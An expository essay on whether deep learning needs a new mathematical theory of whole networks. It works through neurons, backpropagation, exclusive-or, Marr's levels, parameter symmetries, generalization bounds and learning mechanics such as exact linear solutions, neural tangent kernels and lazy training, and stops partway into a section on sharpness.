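# Whether a mathematical theory of what neural networks compute is needed, and how far current theory reaches

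## What is known exactly: one neuron, a network of them, and how training works

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on examples. Today's language models, image recognisers and speech systems use neural networks, the largest of which have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

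Engineers can write down exactly what each small part of a network does and how training changes each weight, but nobody can yet describe in comparable terms what a large trained network does as a whole. Some researchers want a new mathematics of whole networks, and some think one has begun to develop, while others doubt that it is needed or possible. They all agree on how the small parts and training work, and that account is short enough to work through by hand.

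### Neurons and layers

A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and activation function φ, the output is

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

This output is the neuron's activation. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made the standard training method famous, noted that φ can be any function with a bounded slope. Modern networks mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

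A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. Its activations form a vector of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. The whole network is therefore a series of nested functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Without the bend in the activation function, every layer would be linear. As the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* points out, a linear function of a linear function is also linear, so extra layers would add nothing.

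The smallest standard demonstration is exclusive-or, the function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single neuron cannot compute it. The weighted sums for the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the sums for (0,0) and (1,1). Exclusive-or needs both of the first pair to come out higher than both of the second, which is impossible if the totals are equal (and passing the sums through a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, does not help). Two hidden neurons are enough:

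h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer moves the four input points to new positions, where a weighted sum can separate them. The textbook chapter *Breaking Through* treats this change of coordinates as the principle underlying all of deep learning.

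### How training sets the weights

A person chose the weights in that example. In practice, the designer fixes only the architecture, meaning the number of neurons, their arrangement and the activation function. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an architecture as a set of functions, one for each setting of the weights. Training picks one of these functions.

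To do that it needs a score. The loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used half the squared error, summed over all outputs and all training examples. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed put. This rate is the partial derivative ∂E/∂w, and the full set of them is the gradient. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

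new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer picks.

Suppose a neuron has one input, no bias and an activation function that returns its input unchanged. Its weight is 1, the input is 2 and the target is 3. The output is 2, so the loss is ½ × (2 − 3)² = 0.5. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is the error times the input, (2 − 3) × 2 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight becomes 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, the output rises to 2.4, and the loss falls to ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. Each further step multiplies the error by 0.6, so the weight approaches 1.5, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate above 0.5, training fails because each step overshoots the target and increases the error.

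For a weight deeper in the network the derivative comes from the chain rule of calculus. Suppose a second weight v multiplies the first neuron's activation, so that the output is y = v × φ(wx), and call the target d. Then

∂E/∂w = (y − d) × v × φ′(wx) × x

From left to right, the factors are the error at the output, the weight it passes through on the way back, the slope of the activation function, and the input. Each extra layer adds more factors of the same kind. Backpropagation computes the derivatives efficiently, using two passes per example. The forward pass computes and stores every activation. The backward pass carries the error from the output towards the input, reusing products already computed, and gives the derivative for every weight in the network.

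The formula for w now contains v, which also changes at every step. One line of algebra describes the whole course of training for one weight, but two weights require a pair of equations that nobody can solve separately, and large networks have billions of weights. Rumelhart and colleagues also conceded that gradient descent can stop at weights that are not the best available, though in their experiments it rarely got stuck at weights that were much worse.

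### Why full access is not yet an explanation

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for a physics-like theory of training called learning mechanics. They stress that the architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and that experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity, not opacity. Companies keep many leading systems private, so outsiders can study only their behaviour, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. But people who have the weights still face the harder problem of complexity. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges distinguishes the training recipe, which somebody had to write as code, from the result of running it, which nobody wrote.

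Even eleven numbers can be awkward. *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network with two hidden neurons that learned the rule "if x then y else z" on true-or-false inputs. After 10,000 passes through the data its weights, to three digits, were these (the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1):

h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
h₂ = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
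output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The network is accurate to within 1% on every input. Hardly anyone would guess the rule from looking at the network, but a patient reader can work it out. The constant 4.95 makes "true" the default answer. The first hidden neuron changes the answer to "false" unless x is false and z is true, and the second changes it back to "true" when x and y are both true. According to the textbook, realistic networks have too many weights for anyone even to try this.

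However, trained weights sometimes follow a pattern simple enough to explain the network completely. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues described a network trained to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. Training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. In each of the network's two hidden neurons, inputs at mirror-image positions ended up with weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs of a symmetrical row summed to exactly zero. The sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row could sum to zero.

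It did not carry over to slightly larger cases. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 13,002 weights and biases, and it classifies about 96% of new images correctly. The first-layer weights look almost random when plotted as images, although the designer had hoped that this layer would pick out short edges and the next would assemble them into loops and strokes. The network also outputs "5" as firmly for random noise as it does for a real 5, which its accuracy gave no reason to expect.

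AI systems can now read some of a network's structure from its weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra received about 17,000 raw numbers from networks for simple games, with no tools and no way to run the networks. It reliably reconstructed the layout of the games but missed the mechanics, such as which action whacks a mole in Whac-A-Mole. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that game's three-by-three grid in only three of ten runs. How much can be learned from the weights alone therefore depends partly on which model reads them. For now, a model can recover the layout without being able to tell what the network will do, though this limit may well move.

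### Three questions, and Marr's levels

Someone who wants to understand a network may be asking which function it computes, what steps it uses to compute it, or why training produced that network and not another. People arguing about theory often shift between these questions.

Philosophers dispute what it takes for a physical system to compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes half a dozen rival accounts, and *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* defends the view in its title, adding that brains may be among the networks that don't. For an artificial network, "computing a function" can simply mean that the network's arithmetic turns each input into the output that the function assigns to it.

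Exclusive-or is enough to pull the questions apart. Here is another network for it:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This network gives the same four answers as the first one but computes them differently. The first network counts the inputs that are on and makes a correction when the count reaches two, while this one computes the difference between the inputs. Their outputs can differ on other numbers. For the inputs 2 and 0, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. Good performance on the training examples therefore doesn't determine what a network computes on other inputs, as the digit recogniser's response to noise also showed.

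We could know exactly which function a network computes and still not know the steps it takes to compute it. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs a recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back into each other) and a simple forward chain whose outputs follow exactly the same law at a chosen delay. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one neuron inside distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four reaches the same odds in about four trials. Such recordings are easy to make in artificial networks, so this particular ambiguity is easy to resolve, but turning the recordings into an account of the steps takes much more work.

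The network that training produces depends on the data, the learning rate and the random starting weights. *Feedforward Neural Networks* notes that different runs on the same small task can end with quite different weights. We can't tell whether a trained network counts or subtracts just from knowing that gradient descent lowered the loss.

The usual terms for these distinctions come from research on vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) separated three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register computes addition, because the rules people expect a bill to follow are the rules of addition. The middle level is the algorithm and how it represents its inputs and outputs, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying. The bottom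 level is the hardware, which might be cogs or transistors. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, because many algorithms can compute the same function and each can run on many kinds of machine.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, with weights and neurons taking the place of hardware. They are most confident about the top level, because people write the training objective, whereas nobody specifies the algorithms. The objective alone can predict some odd behaviour. A language model is trained to predict the next word or word-piece, so it should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that ought not to matter. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, was right 97% of the time when asked to count the letters in a list of 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29. However, the function a network actually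 computes can differ from the one its builders asked for.

Marr's scheme leaves out the question about training. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, calls this a surprising omission. Poggio, who had worked out the original levels with Marr, proposed adding learning above the top one, and suggested that an account of how a system learns might be deeper than an account of what it has learned. A colleague, Keith Nishihara, replied that learning has its own computational theory, algorithm and mechanism, and so belongs beside Marr's levels, not above them. Nishihara's arrangement suits artificial networks better, because their learning algorithm is fully specified but the algorithm it produces in the weights is not.

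### What "macro-level description" means

Marr also supplied the comparison that people use when they ask for a larger theory. Physicists describe the gas in a bottle by its temperature, pressure and density and the relations among them, rather than with one equation per molecule. They then show that this description agrees in principle with what the molecules do. No single molecule has a pressure, and two bottles of gas can have the same pressure even if the position of every molecule differs.

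A macro-level description of a network would likewise use far fewer variables than there are weights and still predict what the network does. The average of all the weights doesn't qualify, because networks with the same average can behave in completely different ways. A table of every possible input with its output would predict perfectly, but it would be far longer than the list of weights. The first exclusive-or network has a macro-level description with one variable, the number of inputs that are on. That count is enough to predict the output without tracking the individual weights and constants. Nobody has found such a description for a language model or shown that one exists.

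## The case that theory stops at the neuron and a larger theory is needed

In 2019 the mathematician Boris Hanin said in Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* that "we know almost nothing about how neural networks actually work". Hanin compared the networks to early steam engines, which people used first to pump water and later to pull trains. Thermodynamics then explained what happened inside engines of any kind, and according to Hanin, engineers needed that theory to get to rockets. The complaint was mostly practical, since engineers chose the number and size of a network's layers by trying many designs and keeping whichever worked.

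Researchers in 2020 weren't sure what sort of theory to look for. *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?*, a Simons Foundation report from that year on the DeepMath conference, lists the options: studying one neuron at a time, one layer at a time, or the statistics of the whole network. Michael Elad of the Technion doubted that methods borrowed from other problems would be enough.

Spencer Becker-Kahn, a mathematician, later made a version of the argument that starts from AI safety. It concerns interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside trained networks, and especially the low-level kind that takes networks apart into small components. Put together from Hanin, from Simon and colleagues, and from Becker-Kahn's essay *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, which supplies steps 3 to 6, the argument runs as follows:

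1. The architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights are all explicit.
2. Knowing all of these still doesn't tell us how a large trained network does what it does.
3. Many people hope that low-level interpretability will fill the gap, and are spending heavily on it.
4. Its biggest hurdles will be working on large models, quickly and reliably.
5. Clearing those hurdles may well take a much more general mathematical theory than we have.
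6. Mathematics in this area mostly reacts to findings, by adding rigour afterwards or by building narrow models of something already observed. People will therefore have to set out deliberately to build the general theory.

The ingredients are explicit, they don't yet add up to an explanation of a large network, and many people are betting on interpretability. Those are facts, but the claim that scale will be the main hurdle is a forecast. The whole case rests on the judgement that general theory is what would overcome that hurdle. Becker-Kahn hedges this judgement with "might well" and describes the view of how mathematics develops as an impression.

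Mathematicians have proved theorems about whole networks for decades, so theory does not literally stop at the neuron. The claim is defensible if it means that those theorems don't describe what a particular trained network computes.

### An exact account that explains nothing

Two neurons are enough to build the tent map, a function on the numbers from 0 to 1:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

Up to x = 1/2, only the first neuron is active, and T(x) = 2x. Beyond it, the second neuron is also active and the slope changes from 2 to −2, so the graph rises to 1 and then falls back to 0. If we feed the output into a second copy of T, and that output into a third, an input of 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. Each copy stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it in half, which doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph. Ten copies use 20 neurons and give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces,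 each with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024.

We know every neuron's equation in this network and can write out the whole function exactly as a list of 1,024 line segments. The list predicts every output correctly, but someone with only the list could easily miss that the network applies T ten times. We can also use that short description to work out what an eleventh copy of T would do, whereas with the list we would have to draw up a new one.

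Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) uses this map to prove that depth matters. Adding two functions with k and l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, but feeding one into the other can give k × l. A network with a single hidden layer can only add, so it gets at most one bend per neuron and would need at least 1,023 neurons to match our 20. In a larger example from the paper, 2⁴³ evenly spaced points have labels that alternate between 0 and 1. A network of 86 layers with two neurons each labels every point correctly, while a two-layer network with 524,288 neurons per layer gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

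The tent network behaves this way because it was designed to, though, and trained networks usually don't. Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that ReLU networks with random starting weights have, on average, far fewer regions than the maximum. In the paper's experiments, the number stayed low throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would have helped. So the tent map shows that an exact account of a network can obscure a short one, but it gives no reason to think that a short account of a language model exists.

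### Different weights, same function

Another problem with reading the weights themselves is that many different lists of weights give exactly the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the two standard cases. The first is that neurons in a layer can swap places, as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, because the next layer adds up their contributions and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

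The second is scaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because ReLU(3z) = 3ReLU(z). The same holds for any positive number. It depends on the activation function, though, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for the sigmoid.

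A layer of 512 neurons has 512 × 511 × … × 1 possible orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, and 512 freely adjustable scaling factors. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that the counts for separate layers multiply, so ten such layers together have more than 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ orderings.

This is enough to disguise the tent network. Its first term, 2ReLU(x), equals ⅔ReLU(3x). If we give each of the 20 neurons its own scaling factor and swap a few pairs, the network's output stays the same for every input, but a reader would have to undo the scaling to see that it contains ten identical copies.

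So the size of a single weight means very little. Rescaling doesn't change the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight of the same neuron, and a larger theory would have to use quantities like that. But mathematicians understand these symmetries well. *Interfaces and Modules* cites a 1993 result that, for typical weights in a plain layered network, the only changes that always preserve the function are reordering the neurons and the changes that the activation function allows. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes how researchers already use the symmetries to study training. The symmetries are a good reason not to interpret weights one at a time, but they are much weaker evidence that we need new mathematics, because we can allow for them.

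### What networks can represent

The best-known theorem about whole networks is universal approximation, which Telgarsky credits to George Cybenko (1989). A network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on inputs between 0 and 1 as closely as we like.

With one input it is easy to see why. We can divide the input range into 100 equal intervals and join the matching points on the target curve with straight lines, using one ReLU neuron for each bend. If the curve's slope never exceeds 1, about 100 neurons keep the error below 0.01. With more inputs the same method needs a grid, and for an image of 1,000 pixels, with 100 steps per pixel, the grid has 10²⁰⁰⁰ cells. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but we can't use it to determine whether gradient descent will find them or which function a given network has learned. Polynomials can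 also approximate any continuous function on such a range, so the property isn't special to neural networks. According to Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, approximation theory describes what networks can represent before anyone considers training.

Later results are more informative about architecture. Quanta Magazine describes a proof by David Rolnick and Max Tegmark that a task with 100 input variables can require 2¹⁰⁰ neurons in one layer but only 2¹⁰, about a thousand, spread over two. Jesse Johnson proved that if no layer is wider than the number of inputs, the network cannot draw a closed boundary around a cluster of points, however deep it is. These results apply to whole networks and address part of Hanin's complaint about trial and error. They show which designs can do a task, but not what a network with such a design ends up computing.

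### Why networks do well on new data

Classical learning theory asks when a network that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Its answer depends on capacity, meaning how flexible the available set of functions is. If the set is small compared with the number of examples, then a function that fits the examples probably hasn't done so by luck. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, start from one of the simplest bounds of this kind. For N equally weighted functions and m independent examples, the amount by which the true error rate exceeds the training error rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

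√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For a small image-recognition network with 1,649,402 weights, stored in 32 bits each, and 50,000 training images, ln N is about 36.6 million and the bound is about 19. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't be higher than 1, so the theorem is true but gives no information about the network's error rate.

Those figures are for a network in a famous experiment from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained standard networks twice, once with the correct image labels and once with random labels, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. They used CIFAR10, which has ten classes of image, and the larger ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. The results below are from training without the usual methods for reducing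 overfitting, such as randomly cropping the images or penalising large weights.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random labels leave no pattern to learn, so accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The networks still memorised the training labels, even when random noise replaced the images.

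Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method, the number of examples and the training accuracy must be the same for both CIFAR10 runs, because all of these were the same. Since the bound has to allow for the gap of 90 percentage points with random labels, it can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with true ones. The methods used to reduce overfitting didn't account for the difference either. Switching on cropping and the penalty raised accuracy on new CIFAR10 images only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

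Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR10 that is about 103,000 weights, and the network in the table had sixteen times as many.

In the ten years since, theorists have begun to let the bound depend on the trained weights, and in particular on how far they can be compressed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces informative bounds back to a small digit-recognition network in 2017, and notes that bounds for large language models often hold only for compressed versions of the models.

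Finzi and colleagues obtained bounds for language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and found that the bounds tighten as models grow. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2 units per word-piece, and the bound adds 1.8 to that. Random guessing would score about 11, so the bound is informative, though loose. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds within 6–11% of the measured accuracy for models with billions of weights. They bounded only the effect of a final round of training, so they had to count only the changes to the weights. Even so, they needed changes that were on average 14,796 times more compressible than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

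So the classical bounds are still too loose for large networks, but some newer ones are not. This does not settle whether theorists have explained good generalisation. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine the popular explanation that, among all the functions that fit the data, training tends to find simple ones. They object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of functions, and that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual function to success on new data. Compression bounds nearly provide that link, but they depend on a code chosen in advance, and a function that is short in one code can be long in another.

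An example from Zhang and colleagues supports the objection. They fitted a simple model to handwritten digits and measured its simplicity by the overall size of its weights. Preprocessing the images halved the error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but increased the size of the weights from 220 to 390, so the more accurate model was less simple by this measure.

A more basic argument for a larger theory is that even a perfect bound would be a single number, the error rate to expect on data like the training data. Two networks could both have a guaranteed error rate of 5% and still fail on different inputs for different reasons.

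### Tasks with no formula to check against

For exclusive-or or the tent map, we know the correct function independently and can compare the network with it. But nobody knows how to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using the pixels of an image, and the only formulas that do this well are trained networks. Simon and colleagues, who give this example, say this difficulty is why people invented deep learning.

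This makes any proposed macro-level description hard to check. We can test whether it predicts the network's outputs on the images we have, but we have no formula for "cat" to compare it with. Simon and colleagues think this difficulty helps explain why interpretability has remained largely qualitative.

Nobody has found a compact mathematical formula for the difference between cats and dogs, but this doesn't settle whether a larger theory would help, which is awkward for those who want one. A formula may exist, in which case a new theory might uncover it. Or there may be no such formula, and any accurate description must be about as long as the network.

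### Would general mathematics help?

Becker-Kahn is optimistic because of the history of mathematics. Algebraic topology, which assigns algebraic quantities to shapes, began with simple intuitions, such as that a space can have room for a hollow sphere but not for the solid ball that would fill it. Making these intuitions rigorous took long, tedious work on details like how to define the boundary of a triangle when the order of its corners matters. That work gave mathematicians tools they could apply to shapes they had never seen. Becker-Kahn would like the same for neural networks, but warns that the early work won't look like a small version of the problem people care about.

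The other example is mathematical physics. Physicists rely on the representation theory of Lie groups, roughly the study of continuous symmetries, which became so powerful partly because pure mathematicians had developed it for their own reasons. Becker-Kahn concludes that a theory of interpretability would take many experienced researchers many years, and that short grants to beginners are unlikely to produce it. Developing such a theory would work as a safety strategy only if dangerous AI is a long way away. The estimate of many years assumed human mathematicians working at their usual pace. Simon and colleagues, writing in 2026, expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, which might shorten the wait considerably.

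Both examples were chosen because they succeeded, so they don't show how often slow foundational work leads nowhere. Becker-Kahn also raises the doubt that nature, which physics describes, may suit mathematics in a way that a large network trained by gradient descent does not. The essay leaves open how serious this doubt is. One commenter replied that the problem doesn't exist because networks are as natural as anything else. But a natural system doesn't necessarily have a short description, and forecasters still need enormous simulations to predict the weather.

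The same commenter objected to the call for new mathematics because a well-known analysis of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, had needed only existing tensor algebra. Becker-Kahn answered that new mathematics includes new theorems about familiar objects, which narrows the disagreement a good deal. Another reader doubted that deep learning lends itself to mathematics at all, arguing that rigorous theory had produced no significant practical results despite plenty of effort. Becker-Kahn shared some of that worry but thought theory had done better in the previous five years, citing advances such as solvable models of training.

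The commenter also objected to the argument's central claim, writing that general theories of neural networks already exist "in large numbers" and that researchers lack the connections between them.

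## The reply that whole-network theory exists, as a theory of training

Simon and colleagues make the most developed version of that objection in their case for learning mechanics, published in April 2026 and revised in November. They think a theory of whole networks has already begun to form, and that it is a theory of training. It describes how the weights change together under gradient descent and what kind of network usually results, without tracking individual weights.

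The name is a deliberate reference to physics. Mechanics explains how forces move objects through space. In training, the list of weights is the position, the gradient plays the part of the force, and the weights settle where the loss has no easy way down. Simon and colleagues sort their evidence into five kinds:

1. simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly
2. limits, such as infinite width, in which networks become simpler
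3. empirical laws relating a few large-scale measurements, such as the scaling laws that link a model's loss to its size
4. theory that separates the effects of settings such as the learning rate and the width
5. behaviour that recurs in very different networks, including similar internal representations

Most of this work aims to predict average-case behaviour, whereas classical learning bounds must hold in the worst case. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) argues that typical behaviour is more informative, because worst-case results must allow for many pathological situations. An average-case prediction can be wrong about a particular network, but anyone can test it by training a few networks.

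Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology. Mechanistic interpretability takes trained networks apart into features (properties of the input that the network represents) and circuits (connected features or neurons that carry out one step of a computation). Simon and colleagues add that the theory shouldn't try to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be useless.

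### A linear network, solved

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the whole course of training for a network with many weights by leaving out the activation function. The network has two layers of weights but can compute only linear functions, so it cannot represent exclusive-or. Its training is still nonlinear because weights in one layer multiply weights in the other.

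If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, the data affect training only through the correlations between inputs and desired outputs. Standard matrix algebra splits these correlations into components. Each component pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs and has a strength s. For suitable starting weights the components don't interact, and each behaves like a tiny network with two weights, a and b, whose product should end up equal to s. The loss is ½(s − ab)², and for very small steps gradient descent gives

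da/dt = b(s − ab)
db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. We can't solve these separately, but we can find an equation for the product u = ab. The product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). The two equations also imply that a² and b² always change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. If the weights are balanced at the start, with a = b, they stay balanced. Then a² + b² = 2u, and

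du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product grows slowly at first because both weights are small, then quickly, then slowly again as the error runs out. The time it takes to get from u₀ to u is

t = (1/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

Starting from u₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 4 reaches half strength at t = ln(3,999)/8, or about 1.04. A component of strength 1 takes until t = ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. At t = 1.61 the strong component is 99% learned and the weak one only about 2%. The loss therefore drops, stays almost level and then drops again. During the pause, someone watching the loss might easily think that training had finished.

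The second layer causes this ordering. With only one layer, the equation is dw/dt = s − w, and every component reaches half its final value at about t = 0.69, whatever its strength. If the hidden layer has too few neurons for all the components, the network learns only the strongest ones.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 inputs, each linked to 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, although the derivation had assumed specially aligned starting weights. A network with a nonlinear activation function behaved similarly, but the researchers warned that this probably depended on the task.

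The constant a² − b² comes from the scaling symmetry, since multiplying a by 3 and dividing b by 3 leaves their product unchanged. According to Simon and colleagues, the symmetries of ReLU networks and transformers also give conserved quantities, which ordinary training with finite steps changes only slightly and predictably. So although these symmetries make individual weights hard to interpret, they help researchers study training.

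### Infinitely wide networks

We can also keep the activation function and let the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit. Physicists derive the ideal gas law similarly, by assuming infinitely many particles, and it still works for a real bottle of gas.

The main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. For inputs x and x′ it is

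K(x, x′) = the sum over all weights w of ∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w

A small gradient step on the example x′ changes the output for x by −η × K(x, x′) × (the error on x′). The neuron we trained by hand earlier had output wx, with w = 1, input 2, target 3 and learning rate 0.1. The derivative of wx with respect to w is x, so K(2, 2) = 2 × 2 = 4. The error is 2 − 3 = −1, so the step changes the output by −0.1 × 4 × (−1) = 0.4, from 2 to 2.4, as before. It also raises the output for an input of 1 by 0.2, because K(1, 2) = 1 × 2 = 2.

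The kernel of that neuron never changes. The two-weight network abx has the kernel (a² + b²)xx′, which changes during training. The factor a² + b² also appeared in the equation for u.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that when a network's hidden layers are infinitely wide, its kernel K does not depend on which random weights the network started with and stays constant throughout training. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) attributes the first result to the law of large numbers, since random differences between neurons average out. Because the kernel is constant, training with squared error follows a linear equation that we can solve. The trained network's output for a new input x is its starting output plus a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples xᵢ. We can therefore work out the final function without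 training the network.

A rough calculation shows why the kernel stays constant. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n neurons and divides their summed contributions by √n. Changing one neuron's weight by δ changes the output by roughly δ/√n. If all n weights move by δ in the right direction, the total change is √n × δ. To change the output by 1, each weight needs to move only 1/√n, or 0.001 in a network with a million neurons. Jacot and colleagues point out that each neuron's activation changes less as the width grows, although the combined change is large.

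But then the hidden layers keep computing almost exactly what they computed with their random starting weights. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but Simon and colleagues note that everyone agrees it requires the hidden activations to change. In this limit they don't, so the features stay fixed. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

Dividing by n instead of √n gets rid of the problem. The total change in the output is then only about δ, so every weight has to move by about 1 however many neurons there are. Networks scaled like this are in the rich regime and learn features even at infinite width. (The same analysis lets engineers tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.)

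Laziness isn't really about width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and we multiply it by a large enough constant, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. Simon and colleagues reproduce one of their experiments with a "student" network of 200 hidden neurons. It learns to imitate a "teacher" that has only three, on inputs made up of two numbers. The student's output is

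(α/200) × the sum over its neurons of aᵢ × ReLU(wᵢ · x)

With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow and their directions cluster around those of the teacher's three neurons. With α = 30, the weights hardly move, though the loss falls. The original experiment used 20 neurons, varied the size of the starting weights, and had the same outcome. In a larger version with 100 inputs, Chizat and colleagues found that lazier students did worse on new data.

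In the rich run, three directions summarise much of what 200 neurons have learned, which is close to a macro-level description. We can recognise this description because we know the teacher network, but nobody has a teacher network for a task such as telling cats from dogs.

Chizat and colleagues also measured how much lazy training hurts performance on real images. They trained two widened image networks on CIFAR10, once in the usual way and once in the lazy regime.

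| Network | Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | usual | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | usual | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet | lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks also did badly on the training images, which the researchers attributed to some parts of the problem being extremely slow to learn. The gap therefore doesn't measure the benefit of feature learning alone. But a lazy network that other researchers had designed to avoid this difficulty still reached only 77.4%, so the lazy regime is unlikely to explain why ordinary networks work so well.

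Ariosto points out that the limit also holds the number of training examples fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas in real networks the two are usually comparable. Many theorists nevertheless treat a finite network as a rough approximation of an infinite one, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. The lazy theory may have one realistic use, since they cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly lazy, but a model has learned most of its features before fine-tuning begins.

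### Sharpness at the edge of stability

Experimenters found some regularities before theorists tried to explain them. One concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives).

Our hand-trained neuron became unstable at learning rates η above 0.5. The curvature of its loss is 4, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4η, which drops below −1 when η exceeds 2/4. In general, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. We might guess that successful training keeps the sharpness below that limit.

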